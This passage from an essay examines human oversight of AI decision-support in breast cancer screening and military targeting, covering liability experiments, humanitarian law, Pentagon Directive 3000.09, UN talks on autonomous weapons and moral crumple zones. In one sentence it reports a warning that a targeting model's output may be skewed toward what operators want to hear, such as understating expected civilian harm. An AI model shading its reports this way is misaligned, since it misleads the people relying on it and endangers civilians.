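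American rules on mammography are stricter about who reads the images. A qualified physician must interpret each examination, and to stay qualified she must have read at least 960 in the previous two years. Clinics must also follow up suspicious mammograms, but they have to investigate a missed cancer only if they learn of it. A clinic can therefore comply without knowing what share of its patients' cancers it detects.

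### How jurors judge a doctor who overrode the AI

Medicine has the most to fix on the fifth condition. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. The participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions, the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had overridden the AI. In others, the AI had also missed it, or the radiologist had not used AI.

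Jurors blamed the radiologist more often when she had overridden a correct AI. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient after such an override, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. An AI that agreed with the radiologist did little to reduce the blame compared with having no AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong did reduce it, at least in the brain-bleed case.

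The participants read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses and didn't deliberate, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. Their reasoning had some basis, because a correct warning does make a miss easier to avoid. But they knew how the case had ended, whereas the radiologist had seen that warning among many false ones.

An earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a doctor received AI advice about treatment. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar advantage. Under these conditions, a cautious doctor does best to accept AI advice that recommends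 standard care.

In screening, the same incentive leads to over-recall. Suppose a model flags 400 of 10,000 scans, and the radiologist sees good reasons to dismiss 250 of them. One of those 250 women has cancer. A programme that considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall should let the radiologist dismiss all 250, because recalling them would mean 249 needless recalls to find one cancer. But only the woman with the missed cancer is likely to sue, and the software has kept a record of the warning. The radiologist is legally safer if she recalls all 250, which raises the recall rate by 2.5 percentage points.

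The radiologist faces no comparable pressure to question an all-clear. If the AI finds nothing on a scan and she agrees, the experiment suggests that jurors will judge her much as they would have without AI. Liability therefore discourages her from correcting the AI's false alarms and does little to encourage her to look for what it misses.

Hospitals and lawmakers can change this without making patients bear the cost. In Sweden, patients can get compensation for avoidable injuries without proving that a doctor was negligent. In England, the National Health Service pays successful claims against its hospital staff. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also let people claim against the makers of defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But a radiologist whose employer insures her can still worry about her reputation, and missing one cancer doesn't necessarily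 make a program defective.

### The duties of those who attack

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A company that also sold the same recognition software to a hospital would have to comply with the Act only for the hospital use. Armed forces remain bound by international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whatever software they use.

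Under the duty of distinction, a force may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Precaution requires it to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian, and it makes a similar presumption for buildings that civilians normally use, such as homes and schools. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual told commanders to presume that people and objects were protected unless the available information indicated otherwise.

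In proportionality assessments, prediction and judgement are unusually easy to separate. Software can estimate that a strike will kill eight civilians, but someone has to decide whether eight deaths would be excessive. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) worries that the number will replace that decision. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, a limit on expected civilian deaths that armed forces have used to determine who may approve a strike. If the cutoff is ten, a strike expected to kill eight civilians falls below it whether the target is a launcher about to fire on a town or an office where two clerks keep an armed group's accounts, although the law requires a commander to take that difference into account. Dorsey concentrates on the risks but accepts that such software can also help protect civilians.

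Human Rights Watch also argues that what counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, including how urgent an attack is, but that an army shouldn't be able to create a time shortage and then use it as an excuse. British forces tried out a digital targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia in 2025 and said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. If analysts used to check the target during the hours saved, the army chose to give up that precaution.

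This seems right for a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, but it is less convincing for a launcher about to fire, because the enemy has set the deadline. A commander could defend a two-minute review of the launcher but not of the warehouse.

### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It mainly requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each shot. For a system that intercepts missiles, a commander's decision to switch it on in a particular place may be enough. This flexibility is useful because no single rule would suit both a ship's defences and a drone hunting for people, but it makes violations hard to identify.

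The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it doesn't cover software that nominates targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute the omission to a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, citing reports about Israel's military, which seems to have used AI software to help identify, select and nominate targets.

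A weapons policy could apply only to software that nominates or ranks targets, or estimates harm to civilians. This would exclude maps and spreadsheets, which also influence decisions but shouldn't need a weapons policy.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name an accountable person for each attack that involves AI software, have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and conduct legal reviews of the software. They also want systems to keep a readable record of their reasoning, which would help investigators only if it reflects how the system reached its output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a model's output may be skewed toward what operators want to hear, for example by understating the expected harm to civilians.

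The Pentagon also wants to change the directive, for other reasons. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael admitted at a Senate hearing in May 2026 that it "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting machines and space interceptors that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile. The Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its autonomous-warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A new directive could therefore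 permit more autonomy in weapons and still not mention Maven.

Congress has so far mostly asked questions. On 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems and the loss of meaningful human control among its concerns. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The following week, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn,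 2026) set out what legislators should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### The UN talks

Like the directive, the main UN talks do not cover decision-support software. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2013, its members have discussed only lethal autonomous weapons. Their draft definition of these weapons from November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, excludes decision-support software because a person still carries out the attack.

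By November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to start one year of treaty negotiations at the review conference in Geneva that month. The conference, which works by consensus, instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

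Most governments wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement that left a treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. A month earlier, 163 states had supported such negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

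A separate UN process on military AI in general does cover decision support. Governments and other organisations held informal exchanges under it in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until governments put safeguards in place. On 24 November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no technology should put the conduct of war beyond human control. Neither the exchanges nor the speech created new obligations.

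### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest person can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the system. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

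One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on their panel had misled them. They thought it meant that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots made fatal mistakes, but they had suddenly had to take over a task that automation usually did.

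A radiologist could end up in the same position if her clinic expects her to catch the errors of a model whose weaknesses nobody has explained to her. Rosen and Anderson-Samways' accountable person could too. Naming an officer makes it clear whom investigators should question, but it doesn't give her more time or better records. It would be fairer to name the person who can change these conditions, such as the commander who decides how many files each officer must review.

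Some military lawyers reply that commanders and institutions are still responsible when a machine is involved. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, with or without AI. A commander can be criminally liable if she knew or should have known that her subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to act. People also decided whether to buy the software, how to test it and how many targets to set, and investigators can examine each of those decisions.

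This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes it legally impossible to hold anyone responsible, but legal responsibility often has few consequences. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military attributed the attack to human error, made worse by procedural and equipment failures. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, but none faced criminal charges, because investigators concluded that nobody had intended to attack a hospital. Criminal law would probably have treated the mistake the same way if software had contributed to it.

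People disagree about who answers for errors partly because they mean different things by "answerable". An institution can explain an error, compensate the victims and change its procedures without punishing the person who approved the decision. Hospitals already do this to some extent. Armed forces could do more of it, but only after admitting that the error happened.

### A person for every case

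One argument for having a person decide every time is that a model has only the data its developers chose, while a person may notice the football pitch beside a supposed barracks or remember that a patient had an operation last year. Proportionality also has to be judged for each attack, because the civilians at risk and the military value differ. In war, there is a moral argument too, that an army treats a man only as an instance of a pattern if nobody considers whether he should die.

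Supporters of human oversight can answer the usual objection, that people cannot properly review thousands of cases, by limiting the number of cases. Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of military systems to stay within what their users can mentally handle. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 20 officers working 12-hour shifts can review 480 files a day. An army that accepts this position may not approve more than that, so it would have to accept fewer targets or pay for more officers.

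This position fits planned attacks on buildings, where the army usually has time and a mistake is irreversible. It also fits the decision to operate on a woman after a biopsy. It fails on a ship with seconds to stop a missile. It is also hard to defend in screening if the person makes the result worse, as people did on average in experiments where the AI was better alone, because a woman whose radiologist overrules a correct warning does not benefit from having a human decide.

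### Judgement before the cases arrive

A second position is that human judgement belongs with the people who set thresholds, test systems and audit results, rather than with those who review individual cases. A radiologist can't tell from one scan how many cancers the model misses or whether a new X-ray machine has shifted its scores. An engineer who compares 10,000 scores can detect that shift and correct the threshold for every woman screened afterwards. People can also debate a threshold openly, with data and without a queue of cases waiting. Without a shared threshold, hundreds of radiologists may each apply their own, depending on temperament.

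Screening suits this approach because programmes know roughly how common cancer is and eventually learn what they missed. Even in screening, a general rule will be wrong for some women, so somebody has to be able to depart from it when a patient's history makes her unlike the women in the test data.

People who make decisions about a targeting system before it is used have much less information to rely on than their counterparts in cancer screening. Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It is also impossible to decide in advance whether the deaths of eight civilians would be excessive, because this depends on what the attack would achieve.

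Upstream rules may work better for preventing attacks than for authorising them. An army could block every nomination whose latest picture is more than two days old, or every building that any government database lists as a school. Neither rule requires an estimate of how many fighters live in a district. If a rule wrongly blocks a real target, an officer can ask for a new picture, at the risk of losing the target, whereas nobody can reverse an attack that a rule wrongly authorised. Blocking rules work only if the databases are up to date, which they reportedly weren't for the school in Minab.

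### Machines that decide alone

If trials show that a machine does better alone, requiring a human decision means accepting more deaths. Suppose that 60 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, and that a model reading alone misses 10 of the cancers while radiologists who can overrule it miss 12, with the same number of false alarms. Requiring the radiologists' decision would then deny two of those women an early diagnosis. Medicine already lets machines do some work without human review of every result. Laboratory analysers count blood cells without a person recounting every sample, and technicians look at the ones the machine marks as unusual.

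Low-scoring mammograms are the best candidates for being read by a model without a radiologist, but a trial would have to test this directly and follow the women long enough to count interval cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial didn't test it, because a radiologist read every scan. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as a better result, since some of the additional cancers a model finds may be overdiagnosed. Even after a favourable trial, people would have to keep monitoring the model.

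Some military defences already work this way. A system that shoots at incoming shells over an empty sea can save a crew that has no time to decide, and its engineers can test it against real projectiles. In crowded airspace, the same approach can lead to attacks on friendly aircraft, as happened with the Patriot missile system.

Nobody has evidence on attacks against people that is comparable to a screening trial. An army can't attack men at random and establish afterwards who was a fighter, and tests against actors on a range don't reproduce an enemy who hides among civilians and adapts. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. In that case, she can't judge whether the harm to bystanders would be excessive.

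Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, so supporters can fairly reply that a machine would only have to make fewer such mistakes. Comparing the two requires error rates for both, and armed forces have published neither. Even a machine that identified fighters perfectly would need to recognise when one was wounded or trying to surrender, because the law then forbids attacking him.
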